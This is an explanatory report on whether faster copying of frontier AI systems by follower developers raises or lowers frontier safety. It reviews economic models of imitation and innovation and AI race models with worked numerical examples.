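# Does faster imitation by follower AI developers make the frontier safer or less safe?

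## What faster imitation means and whose safety is in question

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and other companies copy them. When one developer, the leader, builds a system with a new capability, another developer, a follower, matches it some months later, partly by learning from the leader. AI safety researchers have argued for about a decade over whether a shorter delay would be good or bad.

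Suppose a leader finishes a new system every January, and its closest follower now matches each one in May instead of September. The leader alone can then sell the new capability for four months instead of eight. Other people have eight months instead of four to test, use and study a second system of about the same ability before the leader finishes its next one. The question is whether that next system will be safer or less safe than it would have been under the old delay.

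This report concerns the safety of the frontier system, meaning the most capable AI system at a given date, whether its developer has released it or only uses it internally. Frontier safety is how unlikely such systems are to fail seriously or cause serious harm. Reliability in ordinary use is part of that, but a system that serves millions of customers well can still cause serious harm in a rare situation that nobody tested.

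### How followers catch up

Publication is the most familiar route to imitation. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by Nick Bostrom, describes researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the source code. Followers can often imitate a system with less information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Even knowing only that something works can help other developers decide where to put their effort.

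A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run, study and modify the model. Ideas spread when staff change employers and, according to Epoch AI, through gossip. And a follower can steal weights or research secrets.

Distillation means prompting one model to generate outputs and then training another model on them, as Helen Toner (2026) described it in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Much of it is routine. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers distil their own large models into smaller ones, and that OpenAI offers its customers tools for distillation. The dispute is over distillation without the permission of the original model's developer. Toner cites a report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributed over 16 million interactions of this kind to three Chinese firms using more than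 24,000 accounts.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* groups these routes under "drafting", a term from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. The term also covers a benefit that doesn't involve copying the leader's model. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and training environments. Vendors often sell the same goods more widely some months later at far lower prices, so followers can save money by waiting.

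### Two ways to measure the delay

"Four months behind" usually refers to the calendar lag, the time since the leader first reached the follower's present capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) computes this lag from a composite of benchmark scores. For a follower's model released on date $D$ with score $S$, the lag is $D - T$, where $T$ is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least $S$. The lag is calculated only from models already released, so it doesn't show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability.

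That second quantity is the catch-up time, or how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. Let $d$ be the distance in capability between the two, $v_L$ the leader's recent rate of improvement, and $v_F$ the follower's rate while the leader stands still. Then, roughly,

$$\text{calendar lag} = \frac{d}{v_L}, \qquad \text{catch-up time} = \frac{d}{v_F}.$$

If the leader gains one unit a month and the follower is four units behind, the calendar lag is four months. If the follower gains only half a unit a month once the leader stops, it needs eight months to catch up.

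The follower is likely to slow down like this because some of its speed came from copying, and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy. The larger figure isn't quite a catch-up time, since a leader that stops today leaves its existing models available for copying, but it suggests that a lot of a follower's speed can come from copying. A forecast in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also gives a catch-up time longer than the calendar lag. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had a calendar lag of four to five months, while the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would bring them level with Anthropic's Mythos Preview about nine months after its release.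 Those trends include whatever the developers gained by copying, so catching up could take longer if the leader stopped.

Avi Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a lead is illusory if a rival can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or copying secrets. The rival might then have a calendar lag of eight months but a catch-up time of a few days.

The difference between the two delays matters for safety because the leader's freedom to stop and fix something depends on the catch-up time. Its extra revenue depends mostly on the calendar lag, since customers buy what is on the market today. If better distillation cuts the lag from eight months to four but also makes the follower more dependent on the leader, the leader could lose a lot of revenue but not as much of its freedom to pause.

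### Three questions about safety

Faster imitation can affect the safety of the leader's next system, the safety of the follower's copy, and what people do with a capability once many of them have it. People often treat these as one question, but they can have different answers.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), someone who distils a model without permission may reproduce its core capabilities but not its safety measures. That danger is real, but it comes from a system behind the frontier and doesn't establish anything about the safety of the leader's next system.

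Misuse would remain a problem even if every copy were as well made as the original, because the risk depends much more on how many people have access than on the quality of the system. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against. The more independent actors have the relevant technology, the harder it becomes to prevent an accidental or deliberate release.

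What follows is about the frontier system. It needs to be kept separate from the other two because a policy can help with one and hurt another. If a leader publishes the weights of a strong model, academics can study its internals and may find flaws that the leader then avoids in its next system. But the release also lets anyone modify the model, including its safeguards. Measures against distillation can have the opposite effects. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning that their models write before answering, and ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that, on early evidence, the data that distillers harvest has fallen by 90 to 99 percent. If the claim holds up, there should be fewer unguarded copies. But outside safety researchers can't see that reasoning either, and they might have found something in it that the developer missed.

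### The early debate: openness and diffusion

The question first came up in discussions of openness. Viktoriya Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016), written for the Future of Life Institute, described a year of discussion that included the announcement of OpenAI, then a new laboratory, and an early version of Bostrom's paper. Bostrom asked what would happen in the long run if developers promptly released their code and findings. He thought openness might speed up AI development, make the race between developers closer, and bring more outsiders into contact with advanced systems.

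Bostrom judged the first pathway fairly weak. He thought a closer race would be bad for work on what he called the control problem, and wider engagement would be good for it. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. He called his conclusions tentative, except that openness about safety techniques seemed to him clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else. His question is narrower than the one about imitation, because it covers only what a leader chooses to share, and followers can also imitate by stealing.

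Ben Cottier's *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* (2022) defines diffusion broadly, as the spread of trained models, datasets, algorithms and code from one actor to another by any means, including leaks and theft. Cottier studied how models similar to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had spread among developers.

He also argues that diffusion benefits the leader as well as its followers. AI research is so broad, and spending produces insights so unreliably, that no single developer is likely to make every necessary discovery first. A leader that can use other people's discoveries reaches the next level of capability sooner. The summary of the project, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, lists this among the most important effects of diffusion, along with changes in who leads, by how much, and how many others are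 in contention.

Cottier also expected closer competition to make developers less willing to accept the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to build a system that reliably pursues what its developers intend. He weighed this against the benefits of closer scrutiny of leading developers, faster progress in alignment research and better defences against misuse. His best guess was that diffusion would on balance speed up progress in capabilities and raise the risk, because more people work on improving AI than on checking it. He didn't claim to have settled the question, and he recommended spreading tools that help developers act responsibly while holding back the more dangerous material.

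### Evidence, investment and pace

Both authors describe several mechanisms at once. For the safety of the frontier system, it helps to sort them into three effects.

The evidence effect is the change in frontier safety that results when faster imitation produces more, or more relevant, shared evidence. Most people expect it to be positive. Bostrom argues that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because a system's failure to do its job is soon obvious, while a hidden flaw may not be. Outsiders help correct that optimism. In the January example, faster imitation gives them four more months with a comparable system before the next one arrives.

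The benefit depends on whether what followers learn reaches the leader and still applies to the new system. Anyone can study a published model, but perhaps only the thief learns from a stolen one. Faster imitation can even do harm if a leader that fears copying hides so much that there is less shared evidence, and the follower catches up anyway. Similarity between systems also weakens the evidence. Bostrom warns that copies of one design may all contain the same control flaw. Ten copies passing a test may therefore be little more evidence of safety than one, and a leader that counts them as ten independent successes will be too confident.

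The investment effect comes from a change in the leader's safety investment, meaning the money, computing power and staff it devotes to making its systems safe and the delay it accepts to do so. Faster imitation is usually expected to lower this investment. A follower that copies sooner reduces appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep, and with it the income that could pay for safety work. Faster imitation also makes the leader more likely to lose its lead if it delays. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system is working. A leader that is eight months ahead can do that work and still be first, but one that is four months ahead can't. He makes the same point about safety measures that reduce performance, such as one that makes a system run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.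 Sweta Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already accepts that the lead over China limits how far developers in democratic countries can slow down.

But competition can also raise safety investment. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. If followers can copy a system's capabilities faster than its dependability, then dependability is the leader's remaining advantage, and faster imitation gives the leader more reason to invest in it. It is much less clear how far this incentive extends beyond the failures that customers notice.

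The pace effect comes from a change in how fast capability advances, which changes how much safety knowledge exists when a given level of capability arrives. The usual expectation is again negative, because shared discoveries speed up everyone, including the leader, and leave less time for safety research. Safety research may not speed up to match because, as Bostrom notes, it tends to be fairly open already and so gains less from further openness. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, since researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of that time about the failures that worry him now. On that view, extra time is most useful when researchers have capable models to study.

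Faster imitation could instead slow the leader's progress if copying takes away enough of the reward for new capabilities. Bostrom draws on an argument in economics, associated with Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow, that firms invest less in ideas whose value they can't keep. A leader in that position might cut both its safety and capabilities budgets. Its next system would then have less safety work behind it, but would also arrive later or be less capable.

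## Economic theory: when copying raises or lowers the rate of innovation

Long before AI companies existed, economists were asking whether copying slows innovators down, mostly in arguments about patents. Their models are about how fast products improve, not safety, so they bear most directly on the pace effect. They also bear on the investment effect, because a leader that loses money to copying has less to spend on safety.

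### The classical argument

Copying an invention usually costs much less than developing it. If rivals could copy a new product at once, competition would push its price too low for the inventor to recover the development cost, and a firm that foresaw this wouldn't develop it. On this view, innovation depends on appropriability, or how much of the value the innovator keeps. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) describes earlier models of economic growth in which easier imitation shortens the time for which an innovator expects to earn extra profit, so firms do less research.

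Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, begin with a version of the argument for a single invention. Two firms each decide whether to pay for research. If one succeeds, the other copies the invention for free, and competition leaves each with at most half of its value. A firm that does the research still bears the whole cost, so the firms pass up some inventions that would be worth more than they cost. Two firms trying different approaches are more likely to succeed than one, but a firm that can copy the result for free may also wait for its rival to do the research.

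### The profit from the next step

A firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much more it earns by innovating than by standing still, which is different from how much it earns in total. A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a firm can build a model of any quality $y$, and its customers could instead use a free model of quality $x$. Customers pay the difference in value between the two, and building the model costs $0.1y$:

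$$\text{profit} = \sqrt{y} - \sqrt{x} - 0.1y.$$

One more unit of quality adds about $1/(2\sqrt{y})$ to the firm's revenue and 0.1 to its costs. These are equal at $y = 25$, whatever the free model's quality $x$ is. The firm's profit is then $2.5 - \sqrt{x}$, which falls to zero at $x = 6.25$. A better free model therefore lowers the firm's profit without changing what it builds, until $x$ passes 6.25 and the firm does better to build nothing.

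Now suppose the free alternative is a copy of the firm's own model, with quality $ky$ for some fixed fraction $k$. Every improvement that the firm makes also improves its competitor. Profit becomes $(1-\sqrt{k})\sqrt{y} - 0.1y$, and the best choice is

$$y = 25\,(1-\sqrt{k})^2.$$

If the copy has a quarter of the original's quality, the firm chooses 6.25 instead of 25. If the copy has 64% of the original's quality, the firm chooses 1.

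The delay before a copy arrives has a similar effect. Suppose a leader releases a new system every January and a follower's copy is perfect and free, so the leader earns nothing once the copy arrives. If the leader has the market to itself for a fraction $t$ of the year, it chooses $y = 25t^2$. So $y$ is about 11.1 if the copy arrives in September and 2.8 if it arrives in May. The exact figures depend on the curve chosen for the example, but the direction of the effect doesn't.

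A post on an AI safety forum uses the same profit difference to argue that open models, if anything, reduce the incentive to race. Let $f(y)$ be what a model of training cost $y$ is worth to a customer per day. A closed developer with $n$ customers considers replacing its model $y$ with a better model $z$ for the next $m$ days. If the best open model stays below $y$, the upgrade brings in $nm(f(z)-f(y))$, and the open model's quality drops out, as in the first case above. But suppose the developer expects the open model to reach $x'$, somewhere between $y$ and $z$, after $k$ days (here $k$ is a number of days). The upgrade then brings in

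$$nk\,(f(z)-f(y)) + n(m-k)\,(f(z)-f(x')).$$

The closed developer's reward for upgrading its model is smaller when the future open model is better or arrives sooner. The post assumes a single closed developer and an open model whose progress doesn't depend on that developer. If the open model instead improves by copying the closed one, the reward for upgrading shrinks further.

Most of the good objections in the replies were about motives other than profit. A government that had thought it was too far behind to compete might start spending heavily once an open model brought its researchers close to the frontier. A developer that cares about having the best open model may release its next one sooner when another developer overtakes it. Founders tend to be unusually sure that they will succeed, so lower expected profit could take a long time to slow them down.

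### Why some copying can speed up innovation

Even for firms that care only about profit, the argument changes when two firms are close rivals. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, each industry has two firms, and the follower must catch up before it can take the lead. When the firms are level, they compete away much of their profit, so either has a lot to gain by moving a step ahead, more than a firm that already leads would gain from another step.

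In the model, a follower catches up with the leader at a rate of $x + h$ per year, where $x$ comes from its own research and $h$ from imitation, so it would eventually catch up even if it did no research. Raising $h$ shortens leads, and all firms put less effort into research. But the firms are also level more of the time, and when they are level, two of them are trying to advance the frontier instead of one.

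In the simplest version of the model, a leader can be only one step ahead and does no research until its rival catches up. If $x_0$ is the effort of each firm when they are level and $\mu_0$ is the share of time they spend level, the frontier advances by $2\mu_0x_0$ steps a year. The effort solves

$$\frac{x_0^2}{2} + (r+h)\,x_0 = \frac{\Gamma_0}{\beta},$$

where $r$ is the interest rate, $\Gamma_0$ is the extra profit from taking the lead and $\beta$ measures the cost of research. Imitation therefore reduces effort exactly as a higher interest rate would, by making future profit count for less. A similar equation gives the follower's effort. The table shows what happens with an interest rate of 3 percent, a gain of 0.5 from taking the lead and a gain of 0.1 from drawing level, both divided by $\beta$. These inputs are for illustration and aren't estimates of any industry.

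| Ease of imitation, $h$ | Effort of each level firm | Share of time level | Frontier steps per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 19% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 58% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 90% | 0.29 |

In the middle row, each firm tries less than half as hard as it would without imitation, yet the frontier moves faster because the firms are level three times as often. In the bottom row, the firms are level almost all the time but have little reason to try to pull ahead.

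Aghion and colleagues find the same rise and fall in growth as copying gets easier in most versions of their full model, where leads can grow to any length. Growth always falls towards zero as copying becomes instant. The main exception to the initial rise is when buyers see the two firms' products as nearly interchangeable. Even a little copying can then reduce growth.

Whether this applies to AI depends on whether copying brings a follower level with the leader. In the economic model, the follower catches up completely, and either firm may take the next step. A developer that distils a model already on sale ends up, at best, near where the leader was some months ago. If it stays that far behind, it may take some of the leader's revenue without creating the close contest that makes both firms work harder. Copying is more likely to speed up innovation when the follower also has strong research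 of its own.

A leader could also respond by hiding its work. In an extension of the model, followers learn only from technology the leader has put to use, and a leader at least two steps ahead sometimes does best to shelve its latest innovation. The AI equivalent would be to keep a new system inside the company, where outsiders can't study it.

The length of a firm's lead also affects its incentive to innovate. In *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012) model legal protection that varies with how far ahead a firm is. The best policy they find protects long leads more than short ones. A firm that is far ahead has the least reason to keep going, but the prospect of better protection gives a firm with a short lead an extra reason to extend it. Aghion and colleagues get a related result when they make catching up harder from further behind.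 Leaders do more research, because each step also makes them harder to catch. Theft of model weights would have the opposite effect, since a thief can close a long gap about as easily as a short one.

### When the copier finds the next invention

Copying can also help the firm that is copied. Bessen and Maskin show this by replacing the single invention in their model with a sequence in which each invention builds on the last, as the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc and Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus. A firm that copies one invention can then work on the next, and it may have ideas that the original inventor lacks. The inventor earns less from its current product but is more likely to have something to build on later.

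Suppose research costs a firm \$1 million half the time and nothing the other half. One firm succeeds with probability 1/2, two firms trying together succeed with probability 3/4, and copying leaves each with half of the value. By Bessen and Maskin's formulas, when research costs \$1 million, the more willing of the two firms will invest in a one-off invention only if it is worth at least \$5.3 million, although society would gain from the research if the invention were worth more than \$2.7 million. When inventions follow one another in an endless sequence, the firm will invest if each is worth at least \$3 million, and society would gain if each were worth at least \$1.5 million. Firms still do too little research, but the range of neglected projects is considerably narrower.

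Bessen and Maskin find that, under stricter assumptions, the inventor may even earn more when a rival copies it. Their argument holds only if copying takes some time or requires an investment that keeps most firms out, because the inventor's revenue would fall to zero if anyone could copy at once and for free. It also assumes that imitators innovate themselves. Cottier's point that a leader can use other developers' discoveries relies on much the same mechanism, and it holds only if followers make discoveries and the leader gets to see them. A company that distils a model, sells the result cheaply and does no research of its own contributes nothing to the next innovation.

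Bessen and Maskin think software fits their theory. American courts greatly strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and the firms that acquired most of those patents then reduced their research spending relative to sales. This is some evidence against the classical view, though research spending can fall relative to sales just because sales grew.

### When copying moves production elsewhere

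*Innovation, Imitation, and Intellectual Property Rights* (Helpman, 1993) models a rich "North" that invents products and a poorer "South" that copies them and makes them more cheaply because its wages are lower. Copying shortens a northern firm's monopoly, but it also moves production to the South, which frees northern workers for research. *North–South models of intellectual property rights* (Park, 2011) explains that if the South copied less, production would return to the North and wages there would rise, making research more expensive and leaving fewer people to do it.

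This effect can outweigh the shorter monopoly, but not by much. In *Asymmetric Intellectual Property Rights Protection and North-South Welfare*, Grinols and Lin (1997) rebuilt Helpman's model and calculated its long-run growth rates. In one set of results, raising the rate of copying from 1.82 to 2.22 percent a year increased the growth in new products from 4.83 to 4.87 percent. They then let the South drop its intellectual property protection while the North kept its own and banned imports of newly copied goods. Wages in the two regions became equal, so copying no longer freed northern labour, and the same increase in copying reduced the growth in new products for the northern market from 5.41 to 4.28 percent.

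Other changes to the model also reverse Helpman's result. *In Support of the TRIPs Agreement* (Jakobsson and Segerstrom, 2012) adds northern companies that can produce in the South, and stronger southern protection then leads to more innovation in the North. Since the theory can go either way, Park looked at data from 1982 to 2004 on 2,858 firms, made up of American multinationals and their affiliates in developed countries. He found that patent protection in developing countries had no statistically significant effect on the firms' research spending. He thinks this is because those countries made up a small part of the firms' market. The result is therefore weak evidence about a follower that can sell to the leader's main customers.

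Computing power is probably the closest thing in AI to Helpman's northern workers. When customers move to a follower's model, the leader can shift the chips that served them to research. But it still has to pay for those chips, with less revenue.

### What a copier doesn't get

A follower with access to a leader's knowledge may still be unable to capture the leader's profit. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) distinguish control over knowledge from control over complementary assets, the specialised infrastructure and capabilities a firm needs to compete. For an AI developer, these include computing power, existing customers and distribution channels. Azoulay and colleagues expect tight control of such assets to keep the generative AI market concentrated among a few firms, as happened in earlier technological upheavals.

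In the square-root example, a copy is worth less to a customer if its developer lacks complementary assets. The copied model might do as well as the original in tests but run slowly because its developer lacks chips, or it might be missing from the software the customer already uses. Because worth is the square root of quality, a copy with 0.64 of the original's quality would otherwise be worth 0.8 times as much as the original. If these handicaps reduce the copy's worth to half the original's, the leader's chosen quality rises from 1 to 6.25.

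This is a strong reply to the classical argument, but complementary assets protect the leader's revenue better than its technical lead. A follower with few customers but enough chips for research can still use what it copied to build the next system. Also, the firm with the best complementary assets may not have the best model. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a large technology company might support open models to weaken other established firms.

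A leader can also invest in making its products hard to reverse-engineer. Henry, an economist at Sciences Po, models this choice and finds that the forms of protection most profitable for the innovator are generally expensive and not very effective. An AI developer that did this would spend a lot on secrecy and still lose some of its advantage.

### From better products to safer systems

In these models, an innovation gives its owner something to sell or a cheaper way of making it. Much safety work does neither. A customer can notice that a coding assistant makes fewer mistakes, but can't easily tell whether the developer has prevented a failure that might occur once in ten million uses. A firm that cared only about sales would spend nothing on preventing such a failure, however long others took to copy its products.

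Faster imitation can't weaken a commercial incentive for safety work where none exists, but it can reduce the profit that a leader would spend on that work for other reasons, such as its staff's concern about the risks. In the example, when the free alternative improves from nothing to a quality of 4, the firm still builds a model of quality 25, but its profit falls from 2.5 to 0.5. So a leader's safety budget might shrink without any visible change in its capabilities.

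Close rivalry also leads firms to improve whatever wins customers. If buyers can see how dependable a system is and will pay for dependability, closely matched firms will compete on it. When buyers can't see certain qualities, close rivalry mostly brings more capable systems sooner instead of improving those qualities, which is the harmful version of the pace effect.

Some of the value of a safety improvement goes to the developer's rivals. A leader that prevents a serious accident also spares its competitors the public reaction and new rules that might follow, and perhaps the accident itself. It can't charge them for this, so it has less reason to pay for prevention than the industry as a whole does, even if nobody can copy its methods. Models of AI races in which a catastrophe would harm every developer start from this problem.

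Competitors can copy the methods too. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, note that an innovator often has to disclose some of its knowledge to profit from it, which helps imitators. A developer that wants buyers to trust a new safeguard may have to show them how it works, and its rivals can then adopt it. That reduces the reward for developing the safeguard first, but it also makes the rivals' systems safer. Bessen and Maskin's argument about sequences of inventions could also apply here, because a follower that adopts the safeguard may find a weakness the leader missed, in time for the leader to fix it in its next system.

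## Race models: how a closer follower changes the leader's caution

Race models include the possibility of a disaster, which economists' models of copying leave out. In these models, developers compete to be first with a powerful AI system. A developer that takes fewer precautions builds it sooner, but a disaster caused by any developer harms them all.

Faster imitation can shorten the leader's lead, leaving less time for precautions. It can also make a lead less valuable, so there is less reason to hurry. The models disagree partly because some include only one of these effects.

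### A small lead and a rival that could cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents a very simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so adding a unit of safety slows a team as much as losing a unit of capability. The winner's AI works properly with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, $1-e$ if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. When $e$ is 1, a team considers a rival's working AI as bad as a disaster.

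Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To win, the follower must choose a safety level more than $\Delta$ below the leader's. If the leader chooses $s$, cutting corners in this way gives the follower a payoff of almost $s-\Delta$, while letting the leader win gives it $(1-e)s$. The follower prefers to lose as long as

$$(1-e)s \ge s-\Delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

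The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or full safety if $\Delta$ is at least $e$.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. If imitation halves the lead, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. But a leader that is 2 units ahead can maintain full safety without risking first place, even after its lead halves to 1. So a closer follower makes the leader less careful only once the lead is short enough for precautions to put first place at risk. This can happen even if the follower takes no risks, because the leader lowers its own safety to ensure that the follower wouldn't gain by taking them. The threat that a follower would take risks seems realistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a laboratory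 race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

Imitation may also bring more teams into the race. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, so the average gap between the best two of $n$ teams is $\mu/(n+1)$. If $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. More teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

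Under this formula, imitation could also leave safety unchanged. If the loser of a race can soon copy the winner's system, losing may not be so bad, which means a lower enmity $e$. If imitation halves both the lead $\Delta$ and the enmity, $\Delta/e$ stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce enmity.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, work out a similar effect for a pledge by every firm to donate a fraction $\tau$ of its prize if it wins. The pledge reduces the enmity from $e$ to

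$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_{wc}}\,e,$$

where $e_{wc}$ measures how much the firms would rather keep the money than see it go to those causes. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own victory, $e_{wc}$ is zero and the enmity halves. That would exactly cancel the effect of a halved lead. At $e_{wc}=0.4$ the enmity falls by only 37.5 percent.

Quick copying would work like such a pledge if the loser could still earn something from its copy. Copying would do little if the first powerful AI gave its owner a permanent advantage, which is what Armstrong and colleagues mean by a race with a single winner.

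### When a leader lets its rival catch up

Teams in that model choose their safety level once, but a real developer can slow down, see what its rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can do this and finds that a leader may choose to wait for its follower.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per period. A safety threshold rises more slowly, at a fixed speed $g$. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, each period carries a chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This chance, called the hazard, may grow with the distance above the threshold. A firm's profit rises at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

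Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further first, but if safety isn't too far behind, it then waits for the follower. Once they are level, both firms go no faster than the safety threshold. The table shows when each pattern is an equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by departing from it alone.

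| Hazard per period | Equilibrium patterns | Range if $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing only | Above 1 |

If both firms slow from full speed to $g$, each firm's profit growth falls by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. When the hazard is below that amount, both prefer to race, even if each could count on the other to slow down. A firm that slows down alone loses more growth, $(1-g)\alpha$, so it slows only if the hazard is higher still. When the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, the comparison uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

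In the middle range, a closer follower can make the leader more cautious. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 per period, the other values in the table, and the leader exactly on the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give racing forever a value of about 0.345 times the leader's current profit per period. If the leader is 0.1 ahead, staying on the threshold while its rival catches up is worth 0.370, so it waits. If it is 0.4 ahead, waiting is worth only 0.339, so it races. The leader switches from waiting to racing at a lead of about 0.29. A leader with a small lead loses little by letting its rival catch up, and the period of shared restraint begins sooner.

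This depends on whether the leader expects the follower to keep racing after catching up. If so, waiting with a lead of 0.1 is worth only 0.340, and the leader races instead. So imitation that brings the firms level can help them both slow down, but only if the follower is willing to. The follower in this model is also never faster than a leader at full speed, so it can gain ground only when the leader slows down, whereas a follower that copies can also gain ground on a racing leader.

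Models differ on whether greater danger makes restraint easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because firms have more to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes states that regard coming second as an infinite loss, so they race however large the catastrophe would be. A state that fears domination by its rival may not see a disaster as worse than coming second, whereas a firm that expects to lose only some profit can decide that it is.

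Pacing also requires each firm to see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model to firms that develop systems in secret and reveal them only after a delay. During the delay, a firm can race without its rival knowing. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, their formulas imply that pacing can continue only if the delay is below about 0.6 periods, the time a cheating firm would take to build a lead of 0.3. A leader that hides its work to prevent copying may therefore make it harder for anyone to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could report on systems before their release. In principle, the evaluators could reveal how capable a system is without revealing how to build it.

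In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. With two teams and $\mu=e=1$, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent if every team knows all of them. A team that discovers it is barely ahead cuts its safety almost to zero. Because the teams choose only once, they can't use the same information to check that a rival is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh note that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also model safety investment by competitors who differ in capability and have incomplete information about those capabilities.

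### What a head start is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what makes competing AI developers go so fast. The model has three labs and covers a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At each moment the hazard from a lab's system is proportional to

$$\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S},$$

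where $F$ is the lab's capability, $\dot F$ is how fast that capability is rising, and $S$ is its stock of safety knowledge. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, and $k(F)\dot F$ is the danger of moving on to a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet.

In Gan's model, each lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses only how much to use for capability research. A slower lab is exposed to the hazard at each level of capability for more months, but it also has more time to learn about safety before reaching the next level. A year of safety research at the standard rate cuts the hazard at every later level by 64 percent. In Gan's main scenario, this reduction outweighs the extra exposure, so a delay reduces the total danger.

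Suppose $N$ labs are racing. If they acted together, they would keep slowing down until one more month of delay reduced total hazard by only $r$, their monthly discount rate. A lab acting alone stops slowing much sooner, when another month would still reduce the hazard by

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the prize, the share of the industry's value that goes to a single winner, and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. In the main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies those odds against a rival by about 2.5. Three labs acting together would delay another month for a 0.25 percentage point reduction in hazard. A lab acting alone would require a reduction of 8.3 points, of which 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. Most of the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.

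| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| A head start counts for twice as much | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| A head start counts for half as much | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| A head start counts for nothing | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

If faster imitation means that an early lab keeps less of the prize, it should have a similar effect to making a head start less valuable. In the model, halving the value of a head start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. This is the classical argument that copying discourages innovation because innovators keep less of the gains, except that here less innovation makes everyone safer.

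Gan also works out the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then advance together, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each lab's research raises the danger from their shared frontier, so each lab takes into account all the danger it adds. The labs therefore choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. If they publish after a delay or keep some research private, part of the contest returns.

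One reason to doubt that faster imitation would help this much is that the labs in the model never run short of money for safety. Their safety spending is fixed, and customer revenue doesn't affect their decisions. The model therefore leaves out the part of the investment effect that most worries critics of faster imitation, in which a leader loses income and cuts its safety budget.

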